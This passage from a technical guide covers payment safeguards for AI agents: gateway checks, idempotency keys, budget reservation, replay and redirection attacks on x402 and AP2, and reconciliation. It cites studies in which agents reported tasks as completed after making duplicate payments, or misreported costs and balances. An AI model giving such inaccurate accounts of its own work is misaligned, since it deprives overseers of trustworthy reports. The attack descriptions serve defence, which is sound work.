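Closure runs in the wallet, before anything reaches the blockchain. It is part of the payer's gateway, the software that checks payments and controls the key or login that releases them. In a test purchase with x402's standard software, a 25 USDC payment to the approved shop went through. When the shop then asked for 26 USDC, Closure rejected the request without signing, which left no signed authorisation that anyone could steal or submit.

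A gateway can also check payments against records that no rail has. Alder's gateway can refuse a payment that breaks Alder's monthly limit of 25,000 USDC, or one for goods that never arrived. The token contract would settle both, because it checks each authorisation separately.

The gateway cannot stop a payment that bypasses it, and it no longer controls a payment once the signature leaves the firm. If Birch grants a credit a minute later, Alder can cancel an unused EIP-3009 authorisation, but a facilitator may submit the authorisation before the cancellation takes effect.

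The rail's limits still apply in both situations. A thief who steals a signed authorisation for 4,860 USDC to Birch can only pay Birch that amount, and only until the authorisation expires, whereas one who steals an unlimited allowance can empty the wallet. The narrowest instruction the rail offers, with a short validity period, is therefore worth choosing even if the gateway works well.

The payment system can enforce some of the gateway's limits. If Alder keeps only 25,000 USDC in the agent's wallet and tops it up once a month, the token contract will enforce the monthly total because the agent has nothing more to spend. A separate bank account can limit bank transfers in the same way if it has a small balance and no overdraft. Neither the contract nor the account checks what Alder owes, so the gateway still has to choose the payee and the amount.

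How much Alder relies on its gateway, rather than on the payment system, depends on the payment. For an agent that buys data at half a cent per request, exact x402 authorisations and a wallet holding $20 may be enough protection. For supplier invoices paid by bank transfer, the bank's system enforces little of what the manager approved, so Alder depends almost entirely on its gateway.

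## Paying once when messages fail or repeat

Alder can pay Birch twice even when the payment order matches the manager's approval in every detail. Messages between Alder and its bank sometimes get lost or arrive late, and resending one can trigger a second payment. Single execution means that the payer's money moves exactly once for each debt, however many messages that takes. It rules out both a second payment and a debt left unpaid because a message was lost.

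Suppose Alder's agent pays invoice 1047 without any protection against repeats.

| Time | Event | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | The agent sends an order for EUR 4,860.00 | Nothing yet |
| 09:00:01 | The bank puts the order in a queue, but its reply gets lost | Nothing yet |
| 09:00:30 | The agent's software stops waiting | "Request timed out" |
| 09:00:40 | The agent asks for today's payments | An empty list |
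| 09:00:45 | The agent sends the order again | Nothing yet |
| 09:01:30 | The bank pays the first order | Nothing |
| 09:01:32 | The bank pays the second order | "Payment successful" |

Birch now has EUR 9,720.00, and the agent reports one successful payment. The agent checked before it tried again, but a timeout can mean that the order never arrived, that the bank paid and the reply got lost, or that the bank is still processing the order. If the list of payments is empty, the order may have been lost or may still be in the queue.

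### Why checking before a retry is not enough

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone cannot guarantee that an agent pays exactly once. An agent that always gets a payment through within ten minutes, even when the original order was lost, must resend a lost order within that time. If the bank has the original order but takes fifteen minutes to process it, the agent sees exactly what it would see in the first ten minutes if the order were lost, so it resends the order and pays twice.

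If the bank guarantees a maximum processing time, the agent can wait that long, plus any delay before payments appear in the list, and then check the list. Otherwise the order needs an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the bank recognise a repeated order and not pay it again.

Li tested nine models in LIMBO, a set of six simulated services that includes billing, email and software deployment. The test deliberately loses, delays or repeats messages and records every action that takes effect. Li instructed the agents to perform each action exactly once. The six strongest models repeated an action in 0.5% of runs when the reply to a completed request was lost, but in 56% of runs when the original request was still in progress.

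At first, few of the simulated actions accepted a key. Li then changed the services so that every action that needed a key accepted one, and reran four of the models.

| Fault | Runs with a duplicate, few keys | Runs with a duplicate, keys everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Reply lost after the action | 9% | 4% |
| Error message although the action succeeded | 21% | 6% |
| Request still in progress | 61% | 9% |
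| Network delivers the request twice | 74% | 7% |

Li caused the fault in these runs, so the rates don't show how often such faults happen at a bank. The billing service also accepted keys from the start. For actions that accepted keys from the start, the strongest models made duplicates in 1.5% of runs in which a faulty request took effect.

Waiting works less well if delays vary widely. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour before checking gave exactly one execution in 84% of runs and took an average of 50 simulated minutes per run. When software outside the model attached keys, the success rate was 94%, at 1.5 minutes per run. Alder can wait longer than most, because an invoice due in two days can wait for the bank's next statement.

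Some software libraries automatically retry failed requests without notifying the agent. In LIMBO, these retries lowered the share of runs with exactly one execution from 72% to 50%. Alder should switch off automatic retries for payments unless every retry carries the original key.

### A key that belongs to the debt

Alder's gateway can build the key from the intent record:

`key = supplier 0212 / invoice 1047 / version 1`

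The supplier number is needed because two suppliers may each issue an invoice 1047. Li's simulated billing service follows Stripe's rules for keys. If an order arrives with a known key and the same details, the service returns the original result without charging again. If the details differ, for example because the agent has changed the account to 9026, the service rejects the order. Alder can safely repeat the order until it gets a reply, because every copy, including the one still in the queue, carries the same key.

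Using a new key for each attempt removes this protection. If the agent's first order carries `0212/1047/1` and its retry carries `0212/1047/1-retry1`, the bank treats them as two orders and pays both. In LIMBO's tests with keys available everywhere and a request still in progress, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate, but both retries in which the agent made up a new key did. In another 56 retries, the original request had no key, and 68% of those ended in a duplicate. The gateway should therefore set the key and overwrite any key the agent supplies.

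*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a different key, a hash of the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time bucket. With hourly buckets, an order sent at 10:59:50 and its retry at 11:00:20 would have different keys. Orders from two agents that both pick up invoice 1047 would also have different keys. Such a key may suit an action that doesn't settle a debt, such as sending a message, but an invoice already has a better identifier.

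The service must also keep the key for longer than the payer's retry period plus the longest possible message delay. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for the tools that agents use in businesses, sets a default of 24 hours. If an order timed out at 18:00 on Friday and Alder tried again 63 hours later, at 09:00 on Monday, a service with that default would pay again. Alder can't change its bank's retention period, so it should stop retrying well before the period ends and check the bank's records after that. Alder can keep its own list of keys permanently, since the keys for even 5,000 invoices a month take up little space.

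A payment that has to change gets a new version number. If the bank rejects an order because the account is short of money, it may return the same stored rejection every time it receives that key, so Alder needs version 2 to try again. Alder also needs version 2 if the debt changes, for example because of the EUR 200 credit for damaged goods. As with a replaced approval, the gateway must not issue version 2 until it has proof that version 1 can no longer be paid.

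### The unknown state

A payment needs a third state for when its outcome is not yet known. Software that records only success or failure will probably count a timeout as a failure, release the reserved money and prompt a retry.

| State | Meaning | Budget | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | The gateway has stored the key | Reserved | Send the order |
| Sending | The order may have left Alder | Reserved | Wait for the reply |
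| Unknown | No clear reply has arrived | Reserved | Ask the bank for the status |
| Paid | The bank has confirmed the payment | Spent | None |
| Rejected | The bank has confirmed that it will not pay | Released | Correct the order and issue a new version |

The gateway has to record "sending" before it sends the order. If it sent the order first and crashed before recording it, the payment would still be marked "ready" after the restart, and the gateway would treat it as new. If it records "sending" first, a crash leaves the payment marked "sending", and the gateway treats the outcome as unknown.

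An unknown payment goes through these steps:

```
status = ask the bank about this key
if the bank has paid:                        mark PAID
if the bank has rejected the order:          mark REJECTED, release the money
if the bank still remembers keys this old:   send the same order, same key
otherwise:                                   stay UNKNOWN, refer to a person
```

If the service answers "no such payment", the payment's status is unknown, not rejected, because the order may still be on its way. The status is also unknown after a general error such as "internal server error". In LIMBO, the strongest models created duplicates in 8% of runs when the service reported such an error after completing the action, compared with 0.5% after a timeout.

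Referring a payment with an unknown outcome to a person worked well in the LIMBO test. Agents made duplicates in 13% of runs when they had no way to check an action, and in 31% when they could check only a list that updated late. The strongest models asked a human operator in 87% of cases when they had no list, but tended to trust the list when they had one. The test's operator always knew the true outcome, but a bank's helpdesk may not.

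The gateway has to keep these states because the agent's own reports are unreliable. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

### Two agents and one budget

Idempotency keys do not prevent overspending, because two agents paying different debts use different keys. If two agents share a grant with EUR 5,000 left and each tries to pay a EUR 4,000 invoice, the keys would not block either payment, although together they exceed the balance by EUR 3,000.

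| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Recorded balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads EUR 5,000 | | EUR 5,000 |
| 2 | | Reads EUR 5,000 | EUR 5,000 |
| 3 | Pays EUR 4,000 and records EUR 1,000 left | | EUR 1,000 |
| 4 | | Pays EUR 4,000 and records EUR 1,000 left | EUR 1,000 |

The agents have spent EUR 8,000, and the record still shows EUR 1,000 available, so a third payment could take the total to EUR 9,000. Capacity reservation prevents this, and in a database it takes a single command:

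```
UPDATE grants SET available = available - 4000
WHERE id = 7 AND available >= 4000
```

The database applies such commands to the same record one at a time, so when agent B's command runs, there is too little money and the command changes nothing. The gateway then rejects the payment before any order leaves Alder.

Google's payment protocol for agents, AP2, allows the same race condition. According to its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the company that checks a budget adds the new amount to earlier payments, compares the sum with the maximum, and updates the running total after approval. If the company's software does this in separate steps, two payments can both pass before either is added to the total.

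### One payment and one delivery in x402

In an ordinary x402 purchase, the buyer's agent can safely resend a signed authorisation, because its nonce works only once. But the buyer could pay twice if the agent signs a new authorisation, with a new nonce, while the old one might still go through.

Sellers face a different problem because the blockchain records payments but not deliveries. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) defines four properties that a secure system should have.

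| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Authorisation soundness | The server delivers only if the payment eventually becomes final |
| Payment–service correspondence | The number of deliveries equals the number of settled payments |
| Replay resistance | Presenting the same payment again brings no further delivery |
| Facilitator k-atomicity | The facilitator does not report a payment as final before it has k confirmations on the blockchain |

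In the researchers' local tests, a server that kept no record of used payments made 50 deliveries when it received 50 copies of the same payment, only one of which settled. Recording each payment's identity before delivery eliminated the duplicates. The researchers also sent 1,000 simultaneous copies of a $0.001 payment to a live server on a test network. In the worst round, the server delivered 248 times for one settled payment.

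A buyer can also lose money when the server's response does not match the payment. In another live test, the researchers copied a buyer's authorisation and submitted it before the facilitator could. The seller received the money, but its server's attempt to settle failed, and the server returned code 402, "Payment Required". An agent that took this to mean it had not paid would sign a new authorisation and pay twice. Before signing again, the wallet should check whether the token contract has recorded the old nonce as used.

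The third weakness is that a server may deliver before the payment is final. A blockchain can replace its most recent blocks, and a payment in them may disappear after the buyer has the goods. Li, Wang and Wang found unpaid deliveries in up to 5.18% of simulated requests when the server didn't wait for any confirmations. That figure mostly reflects their assumption that 5% of such payments would disappear. With 5,000 requests per setting, chance could explain the difference between 5.18% and 5%. They observed no natural replacement of blocks on the test network, and they warn against treating their results as estimates of how often this happens on live networks.

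Waiting for confirmations reduces this risk but delays delivery. In the simulation, the median delay was 6 seconds for three confirmations and 25 seconds for twelve. For Base, the researchers recommend at least three confirmations for goods worth less than $1 and at least twelve for goods worth more than $10.

They also audited three software kits for x402, and none tied a payment to the item it was for. On one live server, a payment for one item could also unlock three others. One kit finished delivering before it tried to collect the payment. The researchers propose that a server take these steps in order:

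1. Check that the signed payment names the requested item and has not expired.
2. Record the payment and item as used in one indivisible step, and refuse them if they are already on record.
3. Ask the facilitator to verify the payment.
4. Wait for enough confirmations, or reserve the funds if the buyer needs a fast answer.
5. Deliver, with an instruction that web caches must not store the response.

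They also propose that the signed message name the only facilitator allowed to submit the payment, and that seller directories screen their listings for manipulation.

Refusing every repeated payment protects the seller but can harm an honest buyer. If the server sends the data but the response gets lost, the server will refuse the buyer's next request even though the buyer has paid. A server could instead store the response and return it to the same buyer, as services with idempotency keys do. This would break replay resistance as the researchers define it, but the seller would lose almost nothing, since the buyer gets only the data it has already bought.

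### Replayed approvals in AP2

A signed mandate can also be reused. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay distinguish repeating the same purchase from redirecting a mandate to another task or merchant. They built a verifier that sits between the agent and the merchant. It computes a digest of the task, agent, merchant and permitted action, and compares it with the digest in the signed mandate. It then records the mandate's nonce as used, in one indivisible step. Their simulation tested each check separately.

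| Checks besides signature and expiry | Same purchase repeated | Mandate redirected |
|---|---|---|
| None | Accepted | Accepted |
| Nonce | Rejected | Accepted |
| Context digest | Accepted | Rejected |
| Both | Rejected | Rejected |

The nonce alone doesn't stop a redirected mandate because the attacker may be the first to use it. These results follow directly from the design, and the comparison verifier was the researchers' own, so they are weak evidence about real AP2 systems. The latency measurement, which is more informative, showed that the two extra checks added about 1.2 milliseconds per request at 10,000 requests a second.

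The paper came out in February 2026 and doesn't name the version of AP2 it examined. Its criticism presumably applies to version 0.1, which was current at the time of the September 2025 announcement that the paper cites. Version 0.2 followed in April, when Google contributed the protocol to an industry body for authentication standards (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

AP2 version 0.2 guards against redirection with the order digests and agent keys described earlier, but its protection against repeated use is weaker. The agent has to wait for a rejection receipt before it uses an open mandate again, and its language model must not be able to alter that receipt. The companies that verify payment mandates "MAY reject" overlapping ones but don't have to, so a payer who relies on AP2 should ask its credential provider whether it rejects them. If a receipt gets lost, the payment's outcome is unknown, and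 the agent has to wait.

Lan and colleagues' verifier ensures that a mandate works at most once, but not that the purchase happens. It uses up the nonce before passing the request to the merchant, so if the merchant's server then fails, the verifier rejects the agent's retry as a replay. An idempotency key would let the retry through and return the original request's result, if there was one.

The verifier stores a nonce for 60 seconds, the same period for which it accepts a mandate. Lan and colleagues suggest allowing about five seconds for differences between clocks. This allowance has to extend both periods. If the verifier accepted mandates for 65 seconds but deleted nonces after 60, a mandate used immediately could be used again in the last five seconds.

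### Hard cases

Birch sends two genuine invoices, 1047 and 1052, on the same day, each for EUR 4,860.00. A key made from the payee, the amount and the date would be the same for both, so Birch would receive only one payment. If the key includes the invoice number, Alder pays both. But the keys also differ if Birch bills the same delivery twice under two numbers, so the preflight check has to catch the duplicate by comparing both invoices with the goods received.

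**A split payment.** Alder and Birch agree on two instalments of EUR 2,430.00. If both carry the key `0212/1047/1`, the bank will treat the second as a repeat and not pay it. The intent record should list each instalment as a separate debt, with keys such as `0212/1047/part-1/1` and `0212/1047/part-2/1`, and the gateway should check that the parts add up to no more than EUR 4,860.00. The agent must not be able to add instalments, because each one permits another payment. AP2 avoids the problem by forbidding an agent to divide the items in one open checkout mandate among several orders.

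Alder pays EUR 1,200 in rent each month to the same account. The key should contain the lease and the month owed, such as `lease-7/2026-12/1`, so that a late retry in January still counts as December's rent. AP2 lets a payer permit several payments under one mandate, such as twelve monthly payments, and the verifier checks that enough time has passed since the agent last presented the mandate. If December's rent goes out late, on 3 January, that check could block January's rent on 5 January, although Alder owes both. Alder's key would allow both payments because it identifies the month owed, not the payment date.

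## Reconciling intended, instructed and settled payments

An idempotency key stops the bank from paying the same order twice, but a clerk could still pay December's rent again on the bank's website. The gateway controls only the payments that pass through it, so Alder has to compare records afterwards to find the others.

Reconciliation means comparing the intent record, the instruction sent and the settled transaction, and explaining every difference. An unmatched record is an exception that someone has to resolve.

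### Three records from three sources

Alder's purchasing and approval systems produce the intent record, its gateway logs the instruction, and its bank reports the settlement. Comparing each pair of records reveals a different kind of error.

| Records compared | What a difference shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and instruction | The error arose before the order left Alder | The order names account 9026 instead of 4417 |
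| Instruction and settlement | The bank or the payee departed from the order, or somebody paid by another route | A shop charges more than the agent ordered |
| Intent and settlement | The debt is unpaid, overpaid or paid to the wrong account | Rent goes out twice |

Comparing intended payments with settled ones finds most errors, but it doesn't show where they arose. If the bank statement shows a payment to account 9026, Alder needs the gateway's log to learn whether the gateway ordered that payment or the bank misdirected it. The log also reveals errors that never settled. If the agent orders a payment to account 9026 and the bank rejects it because the account has closed, the payment won't appear on the statement. Alder would know only that Birch hasn't been paid, and would need the log to see that somebody nearly diverted the money.

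The agent's own report cannot replace any of these records. An agent that misreads an invoice will probably repeat the mistake in its report, so the report will match the incorrect payment. Operator understated the cost of the eggs it bought, and agents in Li's tests usually reported success after making a duplicate.

The same problem arises if the agent copies the bank statement into a spreadsheet, because the spreadsheet is only the agent's version of the statement. The reconciliation software should fetch the statement directly from the bank with a read-only login. The agent should not be able to edit any of the three records.

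### References that join the records

Matching is easiest when the same reference appears in all three records. ISO 20022, the international standard for payment messages, has a field for this, the end-to-end ID. The payer chooses the ID, and it stays unchanged through the whole chain of banks, according to *ISO 20022 Cash Management Reporting (camt.052, camt.053, camt.054)* (2026), a guide from Clearstream, a company that settles securities trades. Alder can put its idempotency key, `0212/1047/1`, in this field and use it to trace a payment on the bank statement back to the order and the debt.

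Payments over Swift, the network that banks use to exchange payment messages, also carry a UETR, or unique end-to-end transaction reference. Swift's *What is a Unique End-to-end Transaction Reference (UETR)?* compares this 36-character code to a parcel's tracking number. Banks along the way must copy it rather than create a new one. The sender gets status updates and, at the end, confirmation that the payee's bank has credited the money or that a bank has rejected the payment. Confirmation of the credit gives Alder more information than its own statement, which shows only that money left its account, but it doesn't show whether the credited account belongs to Birch.

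Banks report to their customers in several ISO 20022 messages.

| Message | Content | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| pain.002 | Status of a payment order | "Accepted" does not mean "paid" |
| camt.052 | Entries and balances during the day | Some entries are still pending |
| camt.053 | Entries the bank has booked, normally for the previous day | Arrives after the event |
| camt.054 | Notice of one or more debits or credits | Banks need not send it |

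pain.002 is the status report that banks send to customers, as the Belgian banking federation Febelfin describes it. An agent could easily misread its codes. Payments Canada's *pain.002.001.10* (2023) includes ACTC, which means that the order has passed technical validation, and ACSP, which means that settlement is in progress. Even ACSC, "settlement completed", refers to the debtor's account, according to Oracle's *Branch/Transaction Level Status Report (L2)*. The money has left Alder, but the code alone doesn't show that Birch has it.

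An entry in camt.053 is better evidence that the bank has made the payment, because that message contains only booked entries. Alder could learn of the payment sooner from camt.054, but BNY, a US bank, notes that a bank and its customer have to agree to use that message.

References can also be missing. In Clearstream's format for camt.052, every entry has an amount, but all the transaction references are optional. Clearstream's *Cross-border Payments and Reporting (CBPR+)* (2026) urges clients to use a unique end-to-end ID or UETR when they announce an incoming payment, and to avoid the placeholder "NONREF". Both fields remain optional in those notices until November 2028. Software should treat "NONREF" as a missing reference, because otherwise it could match any two payments that contain it.

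For card payments, the card issuer gives each approved purchase an authorisation code, and the merchant's bank adds a 23-digit acquirer reference number when it collects the money. One approval can lead to two charges if a shop sends the goods in two parcels. Matching is simpler if Alder uses a virtual card for a single order, because every charge on the card then belongs to that order.

A blockchain transaction hash identifies a transaction but doesn't by itself prove payment, because failed transactions also have hashes and one transaction can contain several transfers. Software has to look up the transaction and check its result, token, recipient and amount, then wait for enough confirmations.

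In an x402 purchase, the facilitator submits the transaction, so Alder doesn't know its hash in advance. But the token contract publishes the nonce of every EIP-3009 authorisation it uses, so Alder can find the hash by searching the blockchain for its nonce. If the nonce is a digest of the order, it also identifies the order.

### Matching line by line

The software tries the most reliable evidence first. In this version, a debt is open if the gateway has sent an order for it and no settled payment has matched it yet.

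```
for each settled entry s:
    1. exact key:         find the open debt with s's reference
                          account, currency and amount agree?    MATCH
    2. payee and amount:  if s has no reference, find open debts
                          with the same account, currency, amount
                          exactly one?                           MATCH, flag it
    3. tolerance:         same account, and a written rule
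                          explains the whole difference?         MATCH, record it
    4. otherwise:                                                EXCEPTION

for each open debt past its posting deadline:                    EXCEPTION
```

A reference identifies the debt but doesn't show that the payment was correct. An order that sends EUR 4,860.00 to account 9026 can still carry the key for invoice 1047, so the software also has to compare the account and the amount. If Alder's bank statement leaves out payees' account numbers, Alder should ask for a format that includes them.

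Matching on payee and amount is much less reliable than matching on a payment's identity, and matching on amount and date is worse still. *When Is a Reconciliation Break Real?* (Sharma, 2026) simulated a business whose ledger and bank reported the same payments at different times. Software that matched on amount and date paired the wrong records in 22.82% of cases under normal conditions. The simulated payments came in only eight different amounts, which made many of them look alike. The four methods that used a payment's identity made no false matches.

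Suppose Alder's preflight check is still in trial mode, where it doesn't block anything, and five payments go out on 30 November. The shelving is bought with a debit card, and the other four payments are bank transfers. All amounts are in euros.

| Debt | Intended | Instructed | Settled 30 November | Settled 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch, invoice 1047 | 4,860.00 | 4,860.00 | 4,860.00 | |
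| December rent | 1,200.00 | 1,200.00 | 1,200.00 | 1,200.00 |
| Shelving | 310.50 | 310.50 | 330.50 | |
| Hazel, invoice 88 | 2,000.00 | 1,980.00 | 1,980.00 | |
| Postage | 75.00 | 75.00 | 75.00 | |
| Total | 8,445.50 | 8,425.50 | 8,445.50 | 1,200.00 |

On 30 November, the intended and settled totals are both EUR 8,445.50, although two of the five lines are wrong. The shop added EUR 20 for delivery, and the agent deducted EUR 20 from Hazel's invoice for an early-payment discount that had already lapsed. Correct totals also hid wrong individual payments in Rupawalla's tests.

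Comparing the payments with the instructions shows where each error arose. Hazel's payment differs from the intent record but matches the order, so the error happened at Alder. The card charge differs from the order, so Alder has to ask the shop about it. With a general tolerance of EUR 20, both errors would have passed the check.

The extra EUR 1,200.00 on 1 December matches no open debt, because the payment on 30 November already covered December's rent. The gateway's log contains only one order for that rent. If the extra entry has the same end-to-end ID as that order, the bank probably carried out the order twice. If it has a different ID or none, somebody paid by another route, perhaps with an old standing order.

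If the software also treated debts as open before Alder had ordered the bank to pay them, it might match the extra EUR 1,200.00 to January's rent and report no error.

### Fees, exchange rates, part payments and late entries

Many differences are legitimate. For example, if Alder sends $5,000 to a US supplier, a bank along the way may deduct a $15 fee, so the supplier receives $4,985. Alder's statement still shows $5,000, so Alder may learn of the fee only from the supplier. When a fee does appear on the statement, Alder should record it on a separate line instead of accepting a smaller payment. Alder can then see its monthly fees, and the agent can't explain away a shortfall by calling it a fee.

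For payments in a foreign currency, the software should match the amount owed and check the exchange rate separately. At $1.10 to the euro, $5,000 costs EUR 4,545.45. If the rate is $1.095 when the bank converts the money, the cost is EUR 4,566.21, and the change in the rate accounts for the extra EUR 20.76. A charge of EUR 4,590.00 would still be below Alder's ceiling of EUR 4,600.00, but it would imply a rate of about $1.089, and Alder should ask the bank why its rate was worse than that day's.

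Two instalments of EUR 2,430.00 can settle one invoice, and one payment can settle several invoices. Alder should record which payments belong to which invoices beforehand, because software that searches for a matching combination will too easily find one that fits by chance. Twenty open invoices averaging EUR 1,000 have 1,048,575 possible combinations, with totals up to EUR 20,000, or about one combination for every two cents. With a tolerance of a few cents, the software could match almost any payment of around EUR 10,000.

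Late entries raise the question of when a missing payment becomes an exception. Sharma proposes a deadline:

`deadline = time of payment + settlement window + longest posting delay`

The settlement window is the period in which the matching movement of money may still happen. In the simulation, this window was zero. The bank posted entries every 60 minutes, and at least 15 minutes after the money moved, so an entry could take almost 75 minutes to appear. Raising an exception after 60 minutes would be premature even if the money never arrived, because the posting delay could still explain the missing entry.

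The deadline is reliable only if the bank keeps to its usual delay. When Sharma made the simulated records arrive late, the four identity-based methods raised false exceptions for 18.3% to 23.0% of the payments that had settled. They broke the matching and deadline rules in at most 1.01% of cases, so nearly all the false exceptions came from late records rather than faulty matching. A firm that counted only its exceptions might respond by lengthening every deadline, and would then take longer to notice money that was really missing.

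Sharma also tested Apache Flink, widely used software for processing live data. In an ordinary setup, it flagged payments as missing too early in 14.9% to 20.1% of cases. It made no such errors when run as a batch job, with all the records available from the start. Alder can wait for complete records, so it is probably better off reconciling after the bank's daily statement arrives. At the end of a month, it has to carry pending payments over, since an order sent on 30 November may not appear until a December statement.

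### How often to reconcile

The longer a firm waits between reconciliations, the more wrong payments it may have made without knowing. If errors are independent and steady, the expected value of those payments is:

`payments a day × average amount × share wrong × days between reviews`

If a firm makes 200 payments a day, averaging EUR 500 each, and 0.5% of them are wrong, it makes an average of one wrong payment a day. Reviewing payments every 30 days instead of daily raises the amount at risk between reviews from EUR 500 to EUR 15,000.

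Delays before and after the review increase the amount at risk. If the statement arrives a day late and staff take another day to investigate, a daily review leaves EUR 1,500 at risk instead of EUR 500. Hourly matching would hardly help a firm that gets one statement a day, and a daily review is of little use if exceptions then wait two weeks for an answer.

These figures are averages, but on about one day in twelve the firm would make three or more wrong payments. An attacker who controlled the agent could divert all 200 payments, worth EUR 100,000 a day. Daily reconciliation would limit such an attack to a day or two, but only a spending cap would limit the loss within that time.

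Frequent reviews also help in different ways depending on the error. If a software fault repeats a payment every day, finding it on the first day prevents the other 29 repeats in a 30-day month. If an agent misreads a single invoice, the money has already gone, and finding the error early only improves the chance of a refund or recall.

### How well AI systems reconcile

Firms may want an agent to do the reconciling as well as the paying. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the data company Mercor and the finance software company Ramp, has 160 tasks, of which 61 are reconciliations. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 59.4% of the grading criteria on the reconciliation tasks. Across all 160 tasks, no model answered more than 2.6% fully correctly in all eight attempts. The researchers chose tasks that were hard for earlier frontier models, so the scores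 probably understate how well agents do on routine work.

Matching totals misled Muse Spark 1.1 when it reconciled a law firm's record of costs advanced for clients with the firm's general ledger. Both showed $0.00, so the model reported that they agreed and that the ledger needed no correction. But the firm had booked $23,500 of lawyers' fees as an expense when they belonged in the account for client costs. The model had retrieved the relevant bills but had not opened the document that authorised the firm to recover the fees.

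Finding the right records can matter more than reasoning about them. *FinRCA-Bench* (Ghawate, 2026) is a set of 2,250 synthetic cases in which a system has to work out why a supplier payment did not reconcile, or recognise that nothing was wrong. A third of the cases contain no error but look suspicious, for example because of a bank fee or a planned split payment. Ghawate gave the same language model records chosen in two ways and compared it with conventional software on 439 test cases.

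| System | Correct cause |
|---|---|
| Conventional machine learning | 95.44% |
| Fixed rules | 84.97% |
| Language model, with records linked to the case | 72.44% |
| Language model, with records that had similar text | 2.05% |

The fixed rules had an advantage because Ghawate wrote one rule for each of the 15 kinds of error in the test. But the gap between the last two rows comes entirely from the records the model received. An invoice and the bank entry that paid it may share almost no text, so a search for similar text rarely finds both. Even with linked records, the model's recall was zero for payments matched to the wrong bank entry, because the search was not allowed to follow uncertain links between the two.

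A correct answer may also rest on the wrong evidence. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models turn invoices, bank statements and contracts into accounts. The best model produced an exactly correct balance sheet in 46% of cases. In a smaller test of Gemini 3 Flash, 52% of the entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents. At Alder, an agent could similarly explain a payment of EUR 1,200.00 by citing a genuine invoice for a different payment of the same amount.

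When ordinary software recalculated the totals and showed the models any differences, the share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. But the smaller models became worse at detecting contradictions between documents, possibly because they focused on making the totals agree.

False alarms matter as well as missed errors. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, hid defects in the accounts and tax filings of synthetic Brazilian companies. They priced each missed defect at the penalty it could bring, and each false alarm at R$250 for the time spent on it. On clean documents, a strong set of fixed rules cost R$108 on average and the best agent cost R$5,699. The gap narrowed on badly scanned documents, where the rules cost R$4,937 and the best agent R$5,986.

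In a follow-up on 60 newly generated companies, adding an agent to the rules found nine more defects but raised 123 false alarms. Finding those defects saved enough to lower the average cost slightly, though the difference could be due to chance. If each false alarm had cost more than about R$581, the agent would have raised the average cost. Using the model only to transcribe scanned pages for the rules to check cost less than adding the agent in 54 cases and more in none. Theodoro and Theodoro treat the follow-up as exploratory because one of its validity checks failed.

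The models in these tests, except those in the Brazilian study, date from mid-2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The results still suggest that fixed rules should match the payments, a model should read documents and propose explanations for exceptions, and a person should check that the records the model cites support its explanation. The agent that made a payment should not explain its exception.

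### Whether the payer got what it ordered

A payment can match all three records and still be for the wrong thing. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026), a June proposal from the company Evolutionairy AI, describes a way to judge this, called clearing. The term here does not refer to the exchange of payments between banks. Clearing tests whether a purchase met the buyer's obligation, meaning the task as the buyer defined it, as well as whether the buyer authorised the payment.

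In the RAILS example, a user tells an agent to buy a 100-watt laptop charger for up to $60 from an approved shop. The agent buys a 65-watt charger for $45. The shop is approved, the price is below the limit, and the shop delivers exactly what the agent ordered. Reconciling the payment would show no difference. RAILS compares the wattage on a product specification with the wattage the user requested, and records that the agent stayed within its authority but failed the task.

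The verdict depends on where the evidence comes from. RAILS has six grades of evidence, and each ranks above those before it in the table, except that neither WIT nor REC ranks above the other.

| Grade | Evidence | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| SELF | The agent's unverified report | "Order completed, charger matches request" |
| SIGN | A report signed by the agent | A signed log entry, which proves who wrote it but not that it is true |
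| WIT | A statement signed by a witness | A warehouse clerk's delivery note |
| REC | A signed receipt from an outside system with no stake in the result | A signed bank statement |
| ATT | A record from protected hardware | A test log from a secure processor |
| PROOF | A cryptographic proof | A proof that a program ran correctly |

Evidence takes the grade of the weakest step it passed through. A bank statement that the agent has retyped therefore gets the grade SELF, which is a good reason to fetch the statement directly from the bank.

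The parties agree in advance on a minimum grade of evidence for each decision. Several checkers then assess the purchase, and each declares the evidence it used. RAILS excludes the result of any checker that relied on evidence below the minimum. For the charger, releasing the money requires at least REC evidence. A language model checks the agent's report and classifies the charger as correct, but RAILS excludes that result because the report is SELF evidence, which ranks below REC.

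Under the rule for combining evidence, a checker that relies on both a witness and an outside receipt gets the grade SIGN, the highest grade that ranks below both. This is awkward for reconciliation because, if the minimum is WIT or REC, RAILS ignores a checker that compared Alder's delivery note with its bank statement, even though it used more evidence than a checker that read only one of them. Alder could avoid this by having one checker confirm the delivery and another the payment, each with its own minimum.

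Receipts also need more careful grading than in the charger example. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan grade the shop's receipt as REC, although the shop has an interest in showing that it delivered. A carrier's delivery record would fit their definition better. Similarly, a merchant's signed AP2 receipt is good evidence of what the merchant accepted, but weaker evidence that the goods arrived.

The main guarantee of RAILS is that no significant settlement will rest on evidence below the agreed minimum. The RAILS paper acknowledges that this follows directly from how it defines the system. RAILS doesn't guarantee that a checker reaches the right verdict, that a witness is honest or that the parties chose a suitable minimum. Its main guarantee assumes that checkers honestly declare the evidence they used.

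Good evidence of the terms may not exist. De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, describe a resort whose website listed a nightly rate and a mandatory charge but did not mention tax. An agent that booked a room there would have the only record of the terms it had seen. In their survey of 330 online merchants, they could determine the full price at only 18. An agent should therefore get the merchant's written confirmation of the total and terms before it pays, and software outside the agent should store that confirmation.

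### Errors that matching records cannot reveal

Reconciliation cannot detect an error in the intent record itself. If Birch's supplier file already contains the wrong account, 9026, all three records of a payment to that account will match.

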